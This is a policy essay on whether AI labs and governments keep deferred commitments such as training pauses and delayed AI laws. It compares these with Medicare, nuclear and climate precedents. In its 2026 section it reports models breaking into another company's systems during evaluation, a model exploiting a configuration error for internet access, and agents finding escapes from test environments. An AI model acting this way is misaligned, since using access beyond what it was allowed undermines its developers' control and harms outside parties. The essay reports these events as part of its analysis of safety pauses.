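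These reports fit present bias well, since each quarter's products offered a quicker reward than the research did. They also fit a loss of confidence in the team or its leaders, which would be closer to a response to new information. Without OpenAI's own records, it is hard to say which mattered more, or whether the company would have made up the shortfall by 2027.

In April 2025, OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

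OpenAI would not be breaking a promise if it used this clause as written. The clause covers the same situation that Anthropic later gave as a reason for removing its pledge, but OpenAI published its version before anyone needed it. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold. In 2026, OpenAI added requirements after a series of incidents rather than relaxing them.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

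In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause was narrower than the headline suggests, since it lasted two weeks and applied only to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for models that OpenAI was preparing to deploy. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

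A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company tightened network restrictions and had teams of AI agents search for ways out of their test environments. The agents found several, which OpenAI said it had fixed.

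OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose that the pause had ended until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

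OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests that found problems with safety, alignment and the way the model handled tasks without authorisation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites the model as an example of what the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its standards. It also acknowledges that the company's new requirements are slowing releases.

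Holding back a nearly finished product probably cost OpenAI more money than going 11 days without training, because the company had already paid to develop the model and could not yet earn anything from it. But holding back a release does not stop research, and customers could still buy OpenAI's existing models.

None of these decisions broke a promise. OpenAI learned something worrying and changed its plans, as a time-consistent company would. The two training pauses show that it could stop large projects at short notice. It restarted training within weeks, once it was satisfied with its own repairs.

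### Anthropic's delay before its next model

Anthropic also had security problems during testing that summer. It suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A longer delay in the autumn affected pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns basic abilities from a large amount of data.

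The thinking behind the delay had appeared in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the recent speed of AI progress had helped convince him that companies must improve their models more slowly. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he announced the delay from November to January and said no incident had prompted it.

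Anthropic had already told investors, in its 26 October filing for a stock market listing, that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. The November essay gave better alignment as a further purpose. The weights are Anthropic's main commercial asset, so at least part of the delay served the company's own interests.

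The companies' pauses differed considerably in scope:

| | Length | What stopped | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | A security breach by its own models |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Higher-risk training environments and some security tests | Models reached outside systems during tests |
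| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | A release planned for October | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | Better security and alignment, with no incident |

Anthropic's last delay is the most relevant to a deferred pause because it came before any accident with the model. It also went further than the revised Responsible Scaling Policy seemed to require. Amodei wrote that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead.

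### What the delay cost and what went on

During the delay, Anthropic continued smaller experiments, which would recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reported that the company had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving over 100 more. Those transfers could outlast the delay and slow later models, but Anthropic could also reverse them.

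The six-week delay to pretraining may have little effect on dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would push them back by a median of two or three days, although he thought this slightly too low. That is around 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Much of AI progress comes from research that continued in the meantime, so the company could use better methods when pretraining began.

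Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, expected more from another measure that Anthropic announced on the same day. After training each model that advanced the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Lifland used a model to estimate that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates are very uncertain, but they show why a modest restriction on every model could achieve more than a single, longer delay.

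Revenue is an equally poor measure of how much the delay set Anthropic back. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic warned in its listing documents that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. But the company kept selling its existing models and released new versions on 9 November. Any loss of revenue would come later, when the next model arrived late.

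Investors did not seem worried. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. The rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because they could have read about it a month earlier. A large index provider was also adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

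Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody else saw the original start date or would see pretraining begin. The post still accepts that the company probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also mentions a longer delay, which Amodei described in October. He said Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

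*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong. One commenter there suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and needed its computing power for their later training anyway, so the "delay" could be part of a normal cycle. Another replied that if the company faked a delay after announcing it so publicly, an employee would probably expose it. That makes an outright lie risky, but it would not stop the company from pausing at a convenient moment.

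### Whether a longer pause would hold

Pausing after an incident requires little patience from a company because much of the benefit comes quickly. A company that has just found a security flaw needs to fix it whatever it thinks about the distant future, and stopping work may also reassure customers and regulators. A long pause before any disaster offers few of these quick benefits.

In the main example, the present-biased government refuses a pause that would bring a loss of 10 now and a benefit of 14 later, because it values the later benefit at only 7.98. If half the benefit came immediately, the pause would be worth −10 + 7 + 3.99 = +0.99, and the same government would agree to it. So a company could be strongly present-biased and still act as OpenAI did in August and September.

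A one-year pause would also last about 33 times as long as OpenAI's September pause and nearly nine times as long as Anthropic's planned six weeks. A company whose rivals were three months behind would lose its lead in the first three months and fall further behind over the next nine. The longer pause could do disproportionate harm to the company, because losing first place may drive away customers, investors and staff who would have tolerated a shorter delay.

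Anthropic's finances would make a long pause particularly hard. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in hand and quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion. He interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow frontier AI development on its own. He wrote this before the 30 November announcement, which showed that the company would accept at least a small delay alone.

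Mowshowitz also expects the founders to keep control through a special class of share. Ordinary shareholders would then struggle to force Anthropic to end a pause early, but could not make the founders continue one. A company with this structure depends unusually heavily on what a few people believe at the time of the decision.

Amodei openly calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer thought safe AI was possible. This is an open-ended promise to stop if the company's leaders change their minds, rather than a promise of a long pause that it might later abandon. thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

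The same critic says that Anthropic and OpenAI are already falling short of another recent promise, to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The companies could have foreseen this difficulty, so it may be a small example of a sacrifice that seemed smaller in advance. Or perhaps nobody knew how awkward the arrangement would be until they tried it.

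The events of 2026 still give some reason for optimism. Companies that had never stopped a major training effort for safety reasons might not have known how, or their staff might not have accepted it. OpenAI now has practice stopping and restarting, and Anthropic has shown that it will delay a valuable project before an accident forces it to. But Anthropic chose to delay when OpenAI had also slowed down, which made the delay less risky. It might choose differently if a rival were about to overtake it.

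Anthropic's January decision on whether to extend the delay should be more informative than its original announcement. An extension while competitors were releasing better models would be good evidence that it was willing to accept a growing disadvantage. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January instead, outsiders will need to know what standard it was waiting to meet, and whether it met that standard, to judge whether the company became safer or just grew impatient.

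## What governments did with duties set to start later

A company can rewrite its own safety policy at will, but a government usually has to persuade a legislature to change the law to escape a legal duty. Legislatures change such laws fairly often when the duty has not started yet. Some have postponed the same duty year after year, while others have carried out closures they ordered a decade earlier. How they wrote the duty explains part of the difference.

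### Medicare fees and nuclear reactors

In 1997 the US Congress adopted a formula for the fees that Medicare pays doctors. The formula set a spending target that grew roughly in line with the economy. If spending on doctors' services went over the target, fees would fall in later years until the government had recovered the excess. Congress let a cut of about 5 per cent take effect in 2002, then blocked every later one with 17 temporary fixes between 2003 and 2014. Most fixes left the excess to be recovered later, so the scheduled cut grew from about 4 per cent in 2003 to 27 per cent in 2012. Congress repealed the formula in 2015, when a cut of 21 per cent was due.

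Congress overrode the cuts 17 times in a row, which is too one-sided a record for new information to explain. But by then few members wanted the cuts at all. The formula was badly designed, because a doctor who ordered fewer tests got the same fee cut as one who ordered more. Still, Congress kept putting off the repeal. Official budget forecasts assumed the cuts would happen, so a repeal appeared to cost well over $100 billion, while each temporary fix cost a fraction of that.

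Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. All three options on the ballot meant giving it up eventually, and parliament then chose 2010 as the end date. The two options that together won most of the votes allowed for a pace that would protect jobs and welfare, and parliament did not set a closing date for each reactor. Sweden then finished six more reactors, doubling its total to twelve. In 1988 parliament decided to close two of them by 1996, but it cancelled that decision in 1991. Several parties agreed in 1997 to drop the 2010 date. Ten reactors were still running in 2010, when parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace them.

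Concern about climate change had grown a great deal since 1980, and nuclear power emits very little carbon dioxide, so new information explains part of Sweden's reversal, but only part. People could have foreseen in 1980 that a country building six more reactors would find it hard to do without them.

Germany closed its nuclear reactors after changing course twice. A 2002 law limited how much more electricity each one could produce, which would have closed the last in about 2022. In 2010 a new coalition that had campaigned for longer running times extended them by an average of 12 years. The following spring, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the same coalition shut eight reactors and set a legal closing date for each of the other nine. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government let the last three run for an extra three and a half months, until April 2023.

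The 2010 extension followed a change of party and the 2011 reversal followed an accident, so neither is good evidence of time inconsistency. The later dates held because nearly all parties had voted for them and because the owners had stopped ordering fuel and training staff for later years. By 2022 a long extension would have needed preparations that nobody had made. None of this shows that closing the reactors was wise, since they could have replaced power from coal.

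### The European Union's high-risk duties

AI laws are much newer, but enough of them have start dates to allow a comparison. The table shows their status in late November 2026.

| Duty | First start date | Current start date | Reason for the change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: banned uses | February 2025 | Same | None | In force |
| EU: general-purpose models | August 2025 | Same | None | In force |
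| EU: stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 | Standards and authorities not ready | Waiting |
| EU: high-risk systems in products | August 2027 | August 2028 | Same | Waiting |
| California: safety plans and incident reports | January 2026 | Same | None | In force |
| Colorado: AI in decisions about people | February 2026 | June 2026, then January 2027 | No agreement on amendments, then a narrower law | Rules adopted, enforcement on hold |
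| New York: RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same | None | Registration open |
| Illinois: independent audits | 2028 | Same | None | Rest of the law starts in January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, introduces its duties in stages. The high-risk stage covers systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, gives two main reasons for the delay to this stage. Member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the harmonised standards, which are technical documents that spell out how to comply, were missing. A company that follows these standards is presumed to have met the law (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

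In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to start the duties for stand-alone systems six months after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the member states kept the final date but dropped the link to standards. According to a timeline by FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for these systems.

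Missing standards explain the delay better than present bias does. Without them, companies would have had to guess what the law required, and regulators would have had little to check them against. But governments were partly responsible for not being ready. The Commission had asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, so it had more than a year's warning that they were late. Even when a government has a sound reason to postpone a duty, it may have procrastinated earlier in preparing for it.

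The delay also had other motives. *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on the final vote, presents the changes as a step towards a more competitive Europe. Niestadt reports that several business representatives had asked for a new timeline, while campaign groups and citizens disputed the need for one. The Commission estimated that the delay would save businesses €68 million to €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical, so this saving was never weighed against the harm that another 16 months without the rules might do.

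Alongside the delays, lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, starting in December 2026. They also set that month as the deadline for existing generative systems to start marking their output as artificial, earlier than the February 2027 date the Commission had suggested.

The December 2027 deadline will be a better test. If the standards are ready well before then and the EU postpones the duties again, it can't use its best excuse, that the standards were late. If the standards are late again, the fixed date will leave lawmakers with the same choice they had in 2026. Companies may also have learned to expect another delay. A company that expects one will spend less on preparing, and can then truthfully tell lawmakers that it isn't ready. Similarly, companies that doubt a pause can build the data centres that defeat it.

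### Colorado's three start dates

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in May 2024. It would have required companies to assess and manage the risk that AI would discriminate in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" and asked for changes before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The law was due to start in February 2026, which left more than 20 months to agree on the changes.

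KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025) reported that the legislature's regular session in 2025 ended without changing or delaying the law. Polis called a special session that August, mainly about the budget, and also asked lawmakers to deal with the AI law. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) reported that five days of talks between Democrats, technology companies, unions and consumer groups collapsed, mainly over how far developers and their customers should be liable for discrimination. Robert Rodriguez, the senator behind the original law, instead moved the law's start date to 30 June 2026. Another lead sponsor, Brianna Titone, took her name off the bill and said she would not support "kicking the can down the road".

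In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* reports that the state's attorney general agreed to a court order that barred him from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block it. In May, lawmakers replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The vote was 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

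Colorado's new law drops the duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, the yearly impact assessments and the duty to report problems to the attorney general, according to *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) by the US law firm Jones Walker. Companies still have to tell people when AI plays a material part in such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the AI's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, let a human reconsider the case.

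The 2025 postponement is the most likely case of procrastination among these AI laws. Lawmakers had known since 2024 that they needed an agreement, but they failed to reach one in one session and put the task off to the next. The extra time was useful, because the 2026 law settles the dispute that had made the talks fail by dividing fault between developers and their customers. Developers are not liable when a customer uses a system in a way they neither intended, advertised nor agreed to by contract, according to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by legislative staff (Vivek, 2026).

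Polis is harder to accuse of time inconsistency, because he already wanted a weaker law when he signed the first one, and he got it. For lawmakers who had wanted the original, the lawsuit backed by the federal government was partly new information, and they may have voted for the replacement to save part of it. The long wait still helped their opponents, who never had to repeal a law that people were already using, because the first version never took effect.

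Businesses were still asking for more time in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) proposed that the duties start no earlier than twelve months after the state published its final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that such a statement would not bind later enforcement decisions. This is the credibility problem of a deferred pause with the sides reversed, since here companies doubt a government's promise to hold back.

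Colorado adopted its final rules in November without that delay. xAI then had 28 days to ask the court to block them, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The duties may therefore begin on 1 January while the attorney general still cannot enforce them.

### Measures that a successor can undo

Colorado's lawmakers needed two bills and two years to weaken their law, but a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This was not a case of time inconsistency, because Trump had never supported the order and his party had campaigned against it. Part of the idea survived in New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same threshold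 to define the models it covers, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Pledges made at international summits can lapse without being revoked. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work out when the risks from an AI model become severe, aiming to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit ended in February 2025 without agreed thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. The governing party had changed in both countries since Seoul, but this explains Britain's refusal less well, because its new government had kept much of its predecessor's AI safety policy.

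The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. It relies on the companies' own safeguards, outside audits and board oversight, and creates no regulator. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cites a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated wording that became the accord. Companies are unlikely to propose terms they would find hard to meet, so keeping to the accord would be weak evidence that they would accept a costly pause. The audits could still be useful if their results become public.

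Federal officials have also tried to block state AI laws. In December 2025, after the Senate had struck out a ban on enforcing such laws earlier that year, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force on AI litigation. The department joined the Colorado case four months later. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) stresses that the Colorado court order limits enforcement temporarily and leaves the statute valid. But when a duty is about to start, a lawsuit can have much the same effect as a postponement, without a vote by legislators.

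### What the November 2026 elections changed

The Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress did not change any of the dates in the table. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the executive order and the litigation task force remain in place, because neither depended on Congress. The White House had also asked Congress for a national law that would override much of the states' regulation. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* describes such a law as far less likely now. This lowers the risk to state laws from Congress, but not from the courts.

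Forecasts for new federal duties differ. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. National Law Review expects hearings and investigations first and warns that many bills may fail before the 2028 elections, since most need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them until January 2029. The more cautious forecast seems more accurate for a pause, because it would need Trump's signature and he rejects even much milder limits.

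Lawmakers can put some pressure on companies without passing a new law. Leading House Democrats have asked five AI developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The request has no legal force, but the Democrats who made it will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

### Dates that have held

Several AI duties have started on time or are on course to do so. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists the EU's bans and its duties for general-purpose models, which both took effect in 2025 as planned. California's law on safety plans and incident reports has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York has set up an office to run the RAISE Act and opened the portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit in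 November. The act's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Duties that start on schedule attract less attention than broken dates, because a postponement produces a debate, a vote and a round of advice from law firms. Suppose 80 of every 100 start dates hold, and journalists cover every broken date but only one in eight of those kept. Readers would then hear about 20 broken dates and 10 kept ones, and would conclude that governments usually back down. In Medicare's case, Congress let most of the other savings in the 1997 law take effect, but people remember the formula for doctors' fees.

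The duties that started on time share features that a long pause would lack. Most of them require a small number of large developers to publish documents and report incidents, which several were already doing. They also tended to start soon after becoming law. The EU's stages were due 6, 12 and 24 months after the Act entered into force, and the first two began on time while the main duties in the third slipped. Colorado's lead time was nearly as long as that of the EU's third stage. Long lead times give opponents more time to organise, but governments also allow more time for duties that are harder to meet, so we cannot tell from these few cases whether the lead time or the difficulty caused the slippage. Among the duties that started on time, only the EU's bans made anyone stop using a kind of AI, and they mostly covered practices that the largest developers did not depend on for their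 income.

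## Independent bodies and statutory targets

Legislators were able to postpone the EU's and Colorado's AI duties because they still controlled the start dates. A government that expects to be tempted to delay can give the later decision to someone who does not share that temptation. Economists call this delegation. Parliament could define in advance what would justify a pause in AI development and let an independent agency decide when to order one.

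In the main example, ministers with a β of 0.6 value the pause at −2.02 when it is due and refuse it. A regulator with no present bias values the same pause at −10 + 13.3 = +3.3 and orders it. A regulator who is as present-biased as the ministers but cares 1.67 times as much about harm from AI also orders it, since 0.6 × 1.67 is about 1. Someone who seems too worried about AI can therefore be the right person to carry out a present-biased government's plan.

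### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does

The best-known argument for this kind of appointment comes from monetary policy. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985) proposed a central banker who gives inflation more weight, relative to employment, than society does, as a remedy for the high inflation that Kydland and Prescott had predicted. Such a banker lowers inflation but does too little for employment when the economy suffers a large shock. Rogoff proved that the ideal banker's weight on inflation is large but not unlimited.

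A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose society wants zero inflation and employment 2 points above normal, and gives equal weight to the squared miss on each. The central bank can raise employment only through surprise inflation. Random shocks with a standard deviation of 1.6 points also move employment, and the bank can partly offset them.

| Central bank's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Fall in employment after a 1-point shock | Society's average loss |
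|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as society's | 2% | 0.5 points | 9.3 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.8 points | 6.0 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 1 point | 6.6 |
| 1, with an assigned target of −2% | 0% | 0.5 points | 5.3 |

Rogoff's method works best here with a weight of about 4. The last row gives a better result by following Lars Svensson's proposal, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, to give the bank society's own priorities but an inflation target below the rate society wants. The bank still overshoots its target by 2 points, but this brings inflation to zero, and the bank still responds fully to shocks.

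Svensson's method works only if the government can measure the outcome and knows how strong the temptation will be. Herrendorf and Lockwood showed in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* that a banker who worries more about inflation can still help when the temptation varies and the government cannot write instructions for every circumstance. Muscatelli (1998) adds in *Inflation Contracts and Inflation Targets Under Uncertainty* that a government unsure of the delegate's preferences may do better to make the decision itself. Both problems would be worse for AI, where the circumstances are less familiar and experts disagree much more about the danger.

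### Whether independence lowers inflation

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared central bank independence and economic performance in 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 per cent inflation. New Zealand, Spain and Italy, which had some of the least independent, averaged more than 7 per cent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so low inflation did not seem to require sacrificing either.

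Countries that dislike inflation may also be the ones that make their central banks independent. Adam Posen argued that a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation explains both low inflation and central bank independence. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries once they accounted for other factors, such as openness to trade. Countries with independent central banks have also gone through deep recessions to bring inflation down, which is surprising if people believed the banks' promises.

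Better evidence of cause and effect comes from Britain, where a new government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates in May 1997. Within weeks, the inflation rate that bond prices implied for the next ten years fell by about half a percentage point. That shows investors expected delegation to lower inflation, at least in a country with a stable legal system. In a study of 72 countries, Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that legal independence for central banks was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often central bank governors lost their jobs was a better predictor of inflation.

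### Britain's carbon budgets

The UK Climate Change Act 2008 delegates much less. It originally required an 80 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2050, and a Conservative government raised this to net zero in 2019. Ministers set a legal limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period about twelve years before it starts. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the limit and reports on progress every year. Ministers may reject its recommendation but must publish their reasons. If emissions exceed a budget, ministers must tell Parliament how they will make up for the excess.

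Setting carbon budgets twelve years ahead gives companies time to plan, but a present-biased government finds distant promises the easiest to make. The ministers who set a budget will rarely be in office when it has to be met. An ambitious budget is therefore weak evidence of commitment. Adopting the policies needed to meet it, in the years before it starts, is better evidence.

Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and its emissions are now about half their 1990 level. The budgets were fairly easy to meet because a financial crisis and a pandemic reduced emissions, and Britain beat the third by about 15 per cent. Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan interviewed 33 people involved in climate policy, who credited the Act with steadier policy and a better-informed debate, though people who work with a law may overrate it. Shaikh Eskander and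 Fankhauser studied climate laws in 133 countries and estimated that each extra law cut emissions per unit of output by 0.78 per cent a year in its first three years and 1.79 per cent a year after that. They did not estimate the effect of laws like Britain's separately.

Courts have enforced the planning duty. In 2022 the High Court ruled the government's net-zero strategy unlawful, partly because the minister had not been told how much each policy would contribute. It rejected the replacement plan in 2024 because ministers had assumed that every policy would work in full. The government published another plan in October 2025. The court required ministers to revise their plans but did not order any particular cut in emissions.

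Honest advice from an independent body can also lead a government to abandon a target sooner. Scotland had annual emissions targets, most of which it missed, and a goal of cutting emissions by 75 per cent by 2030. After warning for years that policies were inadequate, the Climate Change Committee said in March 2024 that the 2030 goal was no longer credible. The Scottish government dropped it the following month, and the Scottish Parliament later replaced the annual targets with five-year budgets.

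Only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act 2008. Yet in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it, and Reform UK also wants to abandon net zero. An ordinary majority in Parliament could repeal the Act. The Act makes falling behind embarrassing for a government that accepts the target, but it does little to constrain one that campaigned against the target.

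### New Zealand's version

New Zealand passed a similar law in 2019, with only one vote against. The law created a Climate Change Commission, five-year emissions budgets, and a separate target to cut methane from farming and waste by 24 to 47 per cent from 2017 levels by 2050. If the country misses a target or budget, a court can only declare that it has done so, and the minister must then respond in parliament.

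In 2024 the Commission recommended raising the lower end of the methane target range to 35 per cent. The government had meanwhile asked a separate panel only how large a cut would stop methane from adding to warming beyond its 2017 level. In October 2025 the government announced that it would lower the target to 14 to 24 per cent, and in November it announced that the Commission would no longer advise on plans for meeting emissions budgets. New Zealand's ministers were thus able to choose different advisers and reduce the Commission's role within six years of an almost unanimous vote.

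### What climate models say commitment is worth

Economists have tried to estimate the value of binding later governments on climate policy. In most of their models, discount rates are lower for more distant periods, so each government wants its successors to protect the distant future more than those successors will want to.

Karp (2004), in *Global Warming and Hyperbolic Discounting*, modelled a succession of regulators who each control emissions for ten years and cannot bind their successors. With a constant discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the first regulator cuts emissions by 25.1 per cent. Adding present bias, with a β of 0.82, lowers the cut to 20.8 per cent. Raising the discount rate to 3 per cent for all dates lowers the cut to 9.8 per cent, so ordinary impatience reduces the cut far more than present bias does.

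Karp also proved that a regulator who could bind all its successors would usually allow more emissions at first but leave less pollution in the end. Commitment lets the first regulator pass more of the effort of cutting emissions to later ones. A government that had secured a future AI pause might likewise take fewer precautions in the meantime.

*Carbon prices for the next thousand years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2013) models generations that each choose their own savings and carbon price, knowing that later generations will do the same. With a constant discount rate of 2 per cent, the best carbon price for 2010 is €8.40 per tonne of carbon dioxide. With a rate of 2.6 per cent for the near future and 0.1 per cent for the distant future, people still save a quarter of output, but the carbon price rises to €116.40.

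Part of this increase comes from how long carbon stays in the atmosphere. Later generations can spend the money that an earlier one saved, but they have no reason to undo its emission cuts, so the cuts work as a commitment device. In the published version, *Consistent climate policies* (2018), this raises the best tax by a factor of 20, compared with a benchmark in which climate investments earn the same return as others. A pause in AI training is easier to undo because a successor can restart the training, though safety research completed during the pause would be harder to undo.

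Iverson and Karp (2017), in *Carbon taxes and climate commitment with non-constant time preference*, asked what a binding law would be worth. In their model, a planner chooses emissions each decade and may also fix them for some decades ahead. In the simplest version, binding all future planners is worth 2.3 per cent of gross world product to the first generation, compared with 13.3 per cent for having a climate policy at all. Binding them for a few decades is worth almost nothing, and the commitment must last 160 years before its value reaches 1 per cent. In the journal version, Iverson and Karp (2021) report that 100 years of commitment adds less than 2 per cent to the value of climate policy.

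The value of binding later planners is low because planners a few decades apart discount the future in nearly the same way. They therefore disagree little, and the disagreements that would be worth settling are centuries away. *Optimal Carbon Taxes with Non-Constant Time Preference* (Iverson, 2012) had already found that the near-term carbon price is the same whether or not the first planner can bind later ones.

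*Mitigating Climate Risk in a Present-Biased World* (Li, Wong and Zhao, 2026), the latest of these models, gives present bias a different role, and the best carbon tax hardly changes with the strength of the bias. In the model, carbon makes buildings and machines wear out faster. People have a β of 0.78, and the present lasts ten years on average. Without any policy, climate damage eventually takes 0.59 percentage points off annual growth. The best policy of a government that shares the bias reduces this loss to 0.37 points, and removing the bias as well reduces it only to 0.34.

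Li and colleagues also find that commitment can do harm. Letting people bind themselves for longer raises welfare if they are fairly willing to shift spending between years, but lowers it if they strongly prefer steady spending, because they can no longer adjust freely to shocks.

These estimates apply less directly to a pause than they might seem to. Planners in the models cannot bind their successors, but the successors still carry out a substantial climate policy. In the main example, a government without commitment drops the pause altogether. Judged one period ahead, the pause is worth 1.88 if the government is bound and nothing if it is not, so the whole benefit depends on commitment. The models also leave out elections and lobbying, which can make governments only a few years apart disagree sharply. Still, the models suggest that the value of binding a successor depends on how much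 the successor will disagree, and a danger can be very distant without causing much disagreement.

### Bodies that speak for future generations

Some countries have created bodies to represent the future without giving them a target to enforce. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. The government sends the committee a report on long-term questions once each parliamentary term, and the committee replies but has no veto. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed, though it also cited the cost.

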